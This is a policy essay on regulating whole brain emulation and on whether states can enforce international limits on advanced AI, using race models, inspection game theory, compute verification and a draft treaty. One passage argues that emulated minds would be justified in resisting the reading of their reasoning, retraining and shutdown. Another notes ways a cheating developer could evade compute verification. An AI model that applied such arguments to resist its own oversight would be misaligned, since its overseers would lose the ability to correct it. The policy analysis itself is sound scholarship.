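Governments have more time to prepare for brain emulation than for AI because the research is at an early stage. It also still depends on things that states can find and restrict access to, such as donated tissue, hospital patients and expensive microscopes. A finished emulation would be much harder to control. It would be a file that people could copy as easily as a model's weights, and it might also be a person with good reason to object to being inspected, altered or switched off.

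### How far the research has come

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed research on five species up to September 2025. The table gives the number of neurons in each and the best results they found.

| Species | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 150 | Whole nervous system, several times | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
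| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | A female's brain and a male's whole central nervous system | About 127,400 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing not yet fully corrected | Single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | One cubic millimetre (0.00007% of the brain) | Networks of human size with mostly estimated wiring |

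None of these models is a faithful emulation. The fly model made 164 predictions that researchers could check against experiments, and 91% were right. But its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the slower chemical signals that adjust a brain's activity.

Researchers published a complete map of the worm's wiring in 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only a few of its behaviours. One team stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

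Eon Systems claimed in 2026 to have emulated a fly, but the claim is disputed. Even if it were correct, emulating a human brain would be a very long way off. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

### Tissue, patients and permission

A laboratory first needs a well-preserved human brain. Tissue starts to decay when blood stops flowing, so the best time to preserve it would be shortly before death, as neuroscientists routinely do with laboratory animals. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) say they know of no jurisdiction that lets anyone do this to a person before legal death. They surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Most thought that, with prompt cooling, it would probably become impossible to trace 95% of the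 synapses between three hours and five days after the heart stops.

No regulator has ever approved such a procedure as a medical treatment. Eight of the 22 could not say when a regulator would, five expected approval between 2060 and 2100, and two thought it would never happen. All 22 chose to work in the field, so they are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

States control access to the best-preserved brain tissue through their laws on death and assisted dying. In 2018 Nectome, an American start-up, planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers with a procedure that would kill them, and hoped that California's assisted-dying law would allow it. After neuroscientists criticised the plan, MIT ended its research contract with the company. A customer could still travel to a country with looser rules, and a laboratory might manage with a brain collected soon after an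 ordinary death.

Ethics committees provide another point of control. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) argue in *Uploading Brain into Computer* that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, covers brain uploading, and arguably research on the finished emulation too, because it extends to identifiable human data. They want volunteers to train for a long time, as the first astronauts did, so that anyone with doubts can withdraw in time. But the declaration is not a law, and the American rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living individual. A company that used its own money to scan a dead donor's brain might not need a committee's approval in the United States.

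Recording a living human brain neuron by neuron requires surgery. Researchers usually do it for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation, or through implants in clinical trials. The optical methods that reach a million neurons in mice also require genetic engineering, which rules them out for people at present. Health authorities could stop large-scale recording by refusing to approve trials.

However, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain in this detail, so they propose that researchers learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then infer how the neurons in a mapped human brain behave. In mice, for example, the size of a synapse already predicts its strength. This would move much of the crucial science into animal laboratories, whose ethics committees consider the animals' suffering and have no reason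 to ask about emulation.

In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the ethicist Jonathan Moreno writes that many rules govern biological experiments that might accidentally produce a smarter animal, such as putting human neurons into a monkey embryo, but that he found none for engineering that might produce a humanlike mind. An emulation project would begin under the strict rules for biology and later move to the looser ones for software. Moreno suggests that companies assess the implications before each critical step, as drug developers do before clinical trials, and that a public agency might check their assessments.

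### Microscopes and money

Mapping a human brain would be the hardest step to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that finishing within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, in facilities they compare to semiconductor plants. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives (2 to 2.8 zettabytes), though compression might shrink them by a factor of up to 128.

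A newer method swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve the synapses. One team used it to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain, so a ten-year project would need 89,000 of them. But light microscopes are cheaper and far more common than electron microscopes. If the method became 1,000 times faster, 89 would be enough, and a regulator that watched only for factory-sized sites would miss the project.

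Public funding also gives governments some influence. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a $150 million programme to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains. A change in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seems to have affected one of its largest projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard to map part of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support, so withdrawing grants may not end the research.

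Mapping a human brain is still far too expensive for almost any private donor. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept falling at its average rate since 1986, the total would take about 70 years to reach $1 billion.

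AI could make that projection far too long. Most of the expense has been paying people to correct traced neurons. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 150 million person-years. An AI system that traced neurons without needing correction would remove this obstacle, and regulators might not notice it because it would look like any other image-analysis software. Progress in AI could therefore weaken a state's control over emulation research, even if that control works well today.

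### Computers that the thresholds miss

An emulation would get most of its abilities from a brain scan, and most of its computing would go into running it, so a threshold based on training compute might miss it.

For simple models of a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons needed the same, emulating a human brain at normal speed would take 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second. Running the emulation for a year would take 8 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's and New York's AI laws, even if those laws counted running a model as well as training it.

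Memory would be the tighter limit. The emulation would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips available in 2025. With cooling, these chips might draw 10 to 20 megawatts, well below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI usually starts to track a data centre. A more detailed model could need far more. In practice, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

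Neuromorphic, or brain-like, hardware fits the thresholds even less well. An ordinary AI chip does arithmetic in step with a clock. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory and processing together, and each artificial neuron computes only when a signal arrives. Kashif and colleagues explain that developers have reported these chips' performance in various units, such as synaptic operations per second or joules per answer. A law with thresholds in FLOP does not specify how to convert these units.

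Counting every signal that crosses a synapse as one operation would not solve the problem. A human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and its neurons often fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. This gives at most 4 × 10^15 signals a second, or about 1.3 × 10^23 a year. The American threshold is nearly 800 times as high.

Kashif and colleagues also think neuromorphic systems would be hard to audit. Many can keep learning while in use, so their connection strengths change constantly. An inspector who approved a system might find it slightly different a few days later, and could not easily repeat the original test.

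Better drafting could fix part of this. A law could cover any simulation with more than a certain number of neurons or synapses, or any model of a particular person's brain, whatever hardware it runs on. Kashif and colleagues want auditors to build on NeuroBench, a set of common tests that measures energy use and delay as well as accuracy. Today's neuromorphic machines would also not be especially easy to hide. Intel's Hala Point, unveiled in 2024, supports 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. Matching a human brain's synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 such machines, drawing 2 to 20 megawatts. But a living brain needs only about 20 watts, so engineers may be able to shrink the machines a great deal.

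### The scientist who edited embryos

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is the best-known recent example of a researcher who broke the rules on human biology. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no serious penalties. He used a forged ethics certificate. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but the Chinese authorities learned of it only after the birth.

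In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The authorities failed to prevent the experiment, but they may have deterred others from repeating it. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not carry them out after Russia's health ministry called them premature. In the years after He Jiankui's conviction, no other researcher publicly claimed to have produced an edited child.

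People had reasons besides punishment to obey the rules against editing embryos. Most scientists considered the method unsafe, and parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos instead. Few people stood to make money from breaking the rules. That may be changing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and it reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. An emulated worker could be worth far more than an edited embryo, so the temptation to break rules on emulation would be stronger.

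He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and inexpensive tools to edit human embryos. Emulating a person would at present take thousands of microscopes and a large staff, any of whom might report the project. But a single success would matter more because an emulation could be copied. Prison stopped He from editing more embryos for a time, and nobody can duplicate the children born from his experiment. Imprisoning the maker of an illegal emulation would not stop copies from running in other countries.

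### What counts as one person?

No one has ever emulated a person, so the claims below about how emulated people would behave are projected from economics, law and human psychology. They also assume that emulation works and that an emulated person would be conscious, though philosophers disagree about the second assumption.

Kent (2019) explains in *Replication Ethics* why people would probably make many copies of a few individuals. Scanning a brain would cost much more than copying the resulting file, and engineers who made one emulation more efficient would improve every copy of it. Suppose a scan cost $1 billion and a copy $1,000. A company could make 10,000 emulated workers from one person for $1.01 billion, while scanning 10,000 different people would cost $10 trillion.

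Kent asks whether running the same life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or about the same. A court would face a version of this question if somebody deleted 1,000 identical copies of an emulated person and left one running. It might treat the deletions as 1,000 killings or as the loss of some backups. If the copies had lived apart for a year, each would have its own memories and perhaps its own friends, and the case for calling the deletions killings would be much stronger.

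### Ninety days at a thousand times human speed

An emulation could also run faster or slower than a living brain. If it runs at *s* times human speed, it experiences *s* days for each day on the calendar. At 1,000 times human speed, a legal deadline of 90 days lasts 90,000 subjective days, or about 246 years:

| Legal period | Time experienced at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| Three hours to carry out an emergency shutdown | 125 days |
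| 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings | 57 years |
| 90-day deadline | 246 years |
| Three-year prison sentence | 3,000 years |

A team of emulated researchers could do several careers' worth of work on a project while officials waited for an answer to their first letter. Procedures meant to protect the accused could also become cruel. If the police held an emulated suspect for 90 days and left it running at full speed, the suspect would spend more than three human lifetimes in custody without a trial.

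A judge could deal with both problems by ordering the host (whoever owns the computers) to slow the emulation to human speed. The judge could also have the emulation paused. It would experience no delay, but any colleagues still running at full speed would have lived through 246 years by the time it resumed. Emulated judges could keep up with fast defendants, but ordinary people would then struggle to supervise the courts.

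For now, a speed limit on emulations would be easier to enforce than it might seem, because a fast emulation would need a site comparable to those that train frontier AI. By the estimates above, running a person at 1,000 times human speed would require the useful output of 65,000 to 860,000 H100 chips, and delays in passing signals between so many chips might make that speed impossible. Slow emulations could run in smaller and less noticeable places.

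### Copies that would die for each other

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that competition among brain emulations would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called these groups superorganisms. For example, a company could save a file of a well-trained, well-rested emulated worker, run a copy for each task and delete it afterwards. The company would save on training and leisure, but only if the copies accepted being deleted.

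Ordinary punishment would have little effect on a member of such a group, because a copy that calmly expects to be deleted soon will not be frightened by the threat of being deleted a day earlier. The state would have to punish the group instead, by taking its property or limiting how many copies it could run, much as it fines a company for what an employee did. Shulman warned that groups working together so well might override everyone else's values.

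He also thought emulations might help solve global coordination problems. For example, a regulator could vet one honest inspector and send a copy to every large data centre. The European AI Office would no longer be short of staff, and each inspector would have good reason to trust the others' reports.

Copies might not stay so loyal, because their experiences would differ from the moment they separated and they might quarrel over who kept the original's home or spouse. Few people today would die for an identical twin. But Shulman's argument does not require most people to be willing to die for their copies. If a handful were, and their copies were cheaper to employ, those copies could soon outnumber everyone else. A legislature could weaken that competitive pressure by banning the routine deletion of workers, provided that employers could not move somewhere without the ban.

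### Competition between hosts

The economist Robin Hanson doubts such protections would last. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he applies standard economics to a world of emulated people, or "ems". He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive humans, living in a few dense cities of computers and earning barely enough to pay for their hardware. The economy might double every month or so. Unless governments coordinated closely worldwide, places that let ems work with few restrictions would outgrow the rest.

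This would give regulators little time. If a host country's output started at a thousandth of the rest of the world's and doubled every month while everyone else's barely grew, it would catch up in ten months. Other countries would have to act within the first few months, before the host became too rich to pressure.

Such growth requires power stations, chip factories and data centres to double every month too. Hanson assumes that emulated workers and machines could build them that fast, but today the largest data centres take almost two years to build. Early on, the host would also depend on foreign chips and customers, as AI developers do. These limits would give other states a chance to intervene, but would weaken as the host learned to make its own equipment.

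Competition might also lead to better protection. Emulated people who could choose where to live would probably prefer a host that promised not to delete or secretly copy them, and hosts that wanted skilled workers would have to make that promise. But if companies owned the files and decided where to run them, hosts would compete for the companies' business by protecting workers less. A right to leave would therefore be important, though using it would be more complicated than human emigration, because sending a file abroad leaves the original behind unless somebody deletes it.

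### When delay adds to the danger

Holding back emulation research for as long as possible, as a government might do to avoid all this, could make emulation more dangerous. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2013) think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are still slow, because its effects would then be more gradual.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the price of computing halves every two years and a ban on scanning delays the first emulation by ten years. Each dollar would then buy 32 times as much computing, so a budget that would have run 100 emulated people without the ban could run 3,200, and society would have less time to adapt.

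This argument applies mainly to bans that stop scanning but not computer development. It also leaves out what a government might do with the extra ten years, such as drafting laws, testing emulations of animals or making computers more secure. And if computing stops getting cheaper, the delay does not increase the danger.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be fairly safe if owners could really control who used their computers. If computing power is easy to steal, emulations could spread without permission and destabilise relations between states. They tentatively favour developing the technology openly, with free software, but only if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 make it harder to be confident that they can be.

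### Human motives and human objections

Emulated people would be much easier to regulate than AI systems in one respect, because they would start with human motives, which governments have dealt with for thousands of years. An emulated scientist might care about her reputation, her savings and her living relatives. She could understand a law, argue against it, obey it anyway and testify against an employer who broke it.

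Human motives don't guarantee good behaviour. People with unusual power often abuse it, and an emulated person who could think 1,000 times faster than any official would have more power than most. Errors in the scan might also leave the emulation confused or mentally ill. An owner who altered it to make it more obedient might remove the conscience or fear of punishment that made it governable. Feygin and colleagues therefore want to choose the first person to emulate very carefully, looking for benevolence and little interest in power. They treat it as inevitable that an emulation would become superintelligent, without fully supporting the claim, but careful selection would make sense even if it didn't.

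In *Ethics of Brain Emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse should then receive simulated painkillers before a simulated operation. Researchers waste some effort if this assumption is wrong, but if they wrongly assume that emulations can't suffer, they may cause a great deal of suffering without noticing. An ethics committee could apply this principle to animal emulations long before anyone attempted a human one.

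Much of what people now propose for keeping AI safe would be unacceptable if done to an emulated person. Developers read an AI model's reasoning, retrain it when it behaves badly, test it in made-up situations, and want to switch it off automatically after a serious alert. Doing the same to a person would mean reading her thoughts, changing her character against her will, deceiving her about where she was, and perhaps killing her. No free person would accept this as a condition of existing. Emulated people who resisted such controls would have a better case than any AI company that has resisted regulation so far.

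A state could protect the public by less drastic means, such as pausing a dangerous emulation instead of deleting it, requiring a warrant before anyone examined its memories, and having an independent trustee hold the saved copies. Consent would still be difficult. Feygin and colleagues imagine a donor who regrets the procedure but finds that ethical rules forbid switching the emulation off. The emulation remembers agreeing to the scan but may not agree to anything that happens afterwards.

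Equal rights would also create problems that no human population has posed. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could multiply extremely quickly. If every copy had a vote, a candidate with enough computers could create a majority before election day. Basic income payments could exceed any budget if every copy could claim them. A government could make copies share one vote, or require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. Both rules would restrict how people reproduce, which most democracies would never do to their human citizens. Without some such limit, though, equal rights might not last.

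### Laws that already deny personhood

Some American states already deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Since 2024 Utah has forbidden its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient, and it defines AI broadly enough to include any software that can simulate humanlike thinking.

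The Ohio bill would almost certainly cover emulated people, but the Idaho and Utah statutes are less clear. A judge might reason that an emulation is software, and therefore AI or at least an inanimate object. A lawyer for the emulated person could reply that nobody designed her intelligence, that the legislature had chatbots and rivers in mind, and that she remembers growing up in Boise. The statutes' plain wording would probably favour the first argument, though that might change once emulated people had human friends and relatives who could vote.

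Even without these laws, an emulated person would start with few legal rights. If the scan destroyed the brain, the original would be legally dead. Her property would pass to her heirs, her marriage would be over, and the company that made the emulation would probably claim to own it. European data protection law might not help, because it doesn't cover dead people's data, although individual countries can protect that data. The US Constitution forbids slavery, but in 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit on behalf of five captive orcas, ruling that the ban protects only humans. An emulated person would have a stronger claim than an orca, and if the federal courts accepted it, their ruling would override the laws in Idaho and Utah.

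In theory, emulations would be easier to regulate if the law denied them personhood. Officials could seize, examine or delete them like any other property, and their owners would be responsible for what they did. But an emulated person without rights, like an AI system without rights, would have little to lose by breaking the law, and she might also escape to a country that would recognise her as a person.

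The same emulation might also escape AI safety laws. California's SB 53 applies to models that developers train on a broad set of data with more than 10^26 operations, and a scan of one person's brain is unlikely to count as a broad set of data. Under current laws, a court could deny an emulated person rights because she is too much like AI, yet also find that her maker doesn't have to publish a safety plan because she isn't the kind of AI the law covers.

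## Can states hold one another to common limits?

Hanson expected that, unless governments coordinated worldwide, the country that hosted emulated workers with the fewest restrictions would outgrow its rivals. Many people argue in the same way that a state that restrains its AI developers will fall behind one that does not, and that the first state to build the most advanced AI may be able to dictate terms to the rest. They conclude that regulating alone is too risky for any government. This argument assumes that finishing first is very valuable, which is true only if the winner can control what it has built. It also assumes that states cannot hold one another to a slower pace.

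### A race without an agreement

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety the competitors in such a race would sacrifice. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The number e measures enmity, so a team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

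Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win and expect a score of (1 − e)s. Or the runner-up can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, win the race and expect about s − Δ. It will do this if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to

s > Δ/e.

If the leader is ahead by Δ and enmity is e, the leader therefore cannot sustain a safety level above Δ/e. At that level, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead grows to 0.5 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can be perfectly safe. Governments could therefore make a race less dangerous by improving relations, even if neither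 slowed down.

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, disaster is more likely when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance is 67%, because a team with a narrow lead has to reduce safety to stay ahead.

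This complicates the case for more transparency between rivals, since inspectors' reports could reveal how close the race is. But the model only describes what happens without a treaty, because its teams can choose how careful to be but cannot agree to stop or check whether the others have stopped.

### Fear of the machine and fear of the rival

Shulman and Armstrong argued in a 2009 conference paper on arms control and AI that the danger could make leaders cooperate. An AI disaster would also harm the country that caused it. A state that lost the race might lose its independence, so leaders unsure of winning would have good reason to bargain.

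Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had expected the opposite. His *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but that advanced AI or molecular manufacturing (machines that build things atom by atom) would make a confrontation between equals unstable. If automated factories could multiply an arsenal quickly, each side would want to begin first. Secret and untested weapons would leave both sides unsure whether they could still retaliate, and leaders would have less time to decide. He thought arms control would then need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if states kept threatening one another.

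These arguments depend on what leaders fear most. A president who thinks the technology itself may kill everyone has a reason to stop the race, but one who thinks it will work perfectly for the other side has a reason to speed up. The same person may believe both, and may change their mind after an accident or an intelligence briefing.

### How good must inspection be?

Suppose that two states can each pause the development of advanced AI or race ahead. The scores below are invented, and State A's comes first in each cell:

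| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| State A races | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between people and an AI. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race and each gets a payoff of 2.

Now suppose that they agree to pause, and that if one of them catches the other cheating in time, both go back to racing. Let d be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating then yields 2 with probability d and 10 otherwise:

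2d + 10(1 − d) = 10 − 8d.

A state that keeps to the pause gets 6, while a state that cheats can expect 10 − 8d, where d is the chance that inspectors catch it. The pause holds if 10 − 8d is no more than 6, so d must be at least 0.5. Inspectors can therefore miss almost half of all cheating and still leave cheaters worse off than if they had complied.

The share of cheating attempts that inspectors must catch depends on the stakes. If a successful cheat were worth 18 instead of 10, as it might be in Gubrud's world, they would have to catch 75%. Shulman and Armstrong's argument implies a lower share. If a state that raced alone had a 50% chance of causing a disaster worth 0, an undetected cheat would be worth 5 on average instead of 10, and neither state would want to cheat, even without inspectors. But this would deter leaders only if they believed their own project was that dangerous, which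 they may find easier to believe about someone else's project.

False alarms make a pause harder to sustain. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest pair of states with probability f, honesty is worth 6 − 4f, and the probability of catching cheating, d, must be at least 0.5 + 0.5f. If false alarms occur 20% of the time, inspectors must catch at least 60% of cheating.

Unlike the two states in the example, real states are not equally placed. A state with a comfortable lead might expect 7 from an open race, and would then refuse a pause worth 6 however good the inspection was. The example also leaves out other countries, private developers whom neither government controls, and elections that replace the people who made the agreement. Inspectors may also find it hard to detect cheating in time. They would have many chances to catch it if it took two years to produce an advantage, but perhaps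 none if it took six weeks.

### From counting chips to checking their work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people.

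Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Manufacturers could report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip to a register, and owners could report each resale and move. Inspectors would then visit data centres, compare the chips in the racks with the register and seal the equipment, as nuclear inspectors seal containers of uranium. Missing chips might mean that somebody was building a secret cluster.

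Learning what the chips are doing without seeing trade secrets is harder. During a training run, a developer could regularly save a copy of its model and the data processed since the previous copy, and give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but would not match an altered copy. Inspectors could pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a sealed computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results with the fingerprints. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

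Rerunning covers only the work the developer declares. Sensors that measure power use could show whether the chips had done much more work than declared, and devices on the network cables could record the traffic between the chips. Inspectors would also have to check that a cluster said to be forecasting the weather was actually doing that.

Engineers, managers and data-centre staff could reveal what the instruments miss. Inspectors could interview them, and a whistleblower programme could offer them rewards and a safe place to live. Each government would also keep using its own spies and satellites, mainly to look for undeclared sites.

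If the detection methods are independent, none of them has to be very good. Two methods that each caught 30% of cheating would together catch 51%, just enough to sustain the pause in the example. But a state that hid a whole site from the register would also hide it from the meters and network devices, so these methods could easily fail together.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
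| Chip register | A few factories that make nearly all advanced chips | Reliable records of chips already sold, resold or smuggled |
| Inspection of sites | Satellite images, seals and cameras from nuclear inspection | A treaty that gives inspectors the right to enter |
| Monitoring of computing | Power meters, network taps and chips with some security features | Devices that a state cannot fool when it has them in its own building |
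| Rerunning of training | The basic method, for cooperative developers | Exact repetition on different machines and a sealed computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some countries | Protection for people who report their own government to foreigners |
| Intelligence | Satellites, intercepted messages and human sources | A way to prove a violation without exposing the source |

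Exact repetition is difficult because chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Over billions of steps these differences grow, and a cheat could blame them for a mismatch. Engineers can force the chips to work in a fixed order, but this usually slows them down.

The monitoring devices may take longer to perfect, because they have to resist a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested. States could set up the register and inspections much sooner, and these alone would reveal most large new projects.

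### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has written a treaty that would rely on such methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt dangerous AI advances until development could continue without risks such as human extinction, but people could keep using current, safe applications.

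The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The chip limit supports the training limit, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A small company or a university department could own a few chips without inspection, but no developer could train a new frontier model.

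Better algorithms could still improve models under that ceiling, so the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include research on better methods for training models over home internet connections. The research ban is the weakest part of the proposal, because an idea for a more efficient algorithm may exist only in a researcher's notebook, and the same idea may improve a medical scanner.

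An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues emphasize verification far more because they expect the parties to distrust one another. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### How much power would enforcement take?

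Even people who fear advanced AI may fear treaty enforcement more. A government that monitors every large computer and forbids certain kinds of research could use the same powers against its opponents, and an international body that decides who may train a model would have great influence. Baker and colleagues want safeguards against abuse and concentrations of power.

The objection applies much more strongly to limits on research than to limits on hardware. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors visit private factories in member countries. Companies can cover documents and equipment unrelated to the inspection, and in the United States officials need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Large data centres are far fewer than chemical plants, and similar rules could protect their owners. A ban on research would require officials to read scientists' drafts, follow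 their conversations and judge which ideas were dangerous. Scientists in a democracy would resist that, and many voters would support them.

Enforcement would also become more intrusive as dangerous models needed less hardware. States could agree in advance to let the treaty expire or renegotiate it before inspectors had to enter homes and offices, but that would mean accepting that somebody would eventually build what the treaty forbade.

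### What happened to earlier treaties

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The treaty's inspections are only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of building a bomb also limited the spread.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first mainly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that accept them. Inspectors had more success at detection in North Korea, where they found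 in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, because other governments were unwilling to do what was needed to stop it.

Iraq worked on a bomb in secret for years without finishing one, so even a late discovery came soon enough. AI inspectors would have less time, since a training run may last only weeks or months. Their best chance of acting in time would be to find a new data centre during its construction, which takes nearly two years, rather than after its chips were running.

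The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it. The West learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets.

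A large organisation can therefore break a treaty for well over a decade if nobody has the right to inspect it. The case also casts doubt on how much whistleblowers can achieve in a closed state. Thousands of Soviet scientists knew about the programme, but they had been told that the Americans were cheating too, and anyone who talked could expect severe punishment. Pasechnik's evidence was decisive, but no treaty could have relied on him to come forward sooner.

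Frontier AI training currently needs large, expensive sites that outsiders can find, as a nuclear programme does. But like biological research, it uses equipment with many peaceful purposes, and a model's owner can hide a small amount of dangerous work inside legitimate research. If the necessary sites become smaller, AI treaties will depend more on honesty, as the ban on biological weapons does.

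### Threatening sabotage instead

States that cannot agree on limits might still restrain one another by threatening to destroy any project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

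Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI and endangers everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect other great powers to act before the project is complete. These powers might begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that corrupt a training run, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. If every state expects this response, none gains by attempting to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

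MAIM has the great advantage of needing no signed agreement. But each state must still know how far its rivals have progressed, with much less help than inspectors would get under a treaty. The trigger for a strike is also unclear, because a dangerous training run, unlike a nuclear attack, may look ordinary until it produces results. A state might strike too late, or attack a commercial data centre because of mistaken intelligence.

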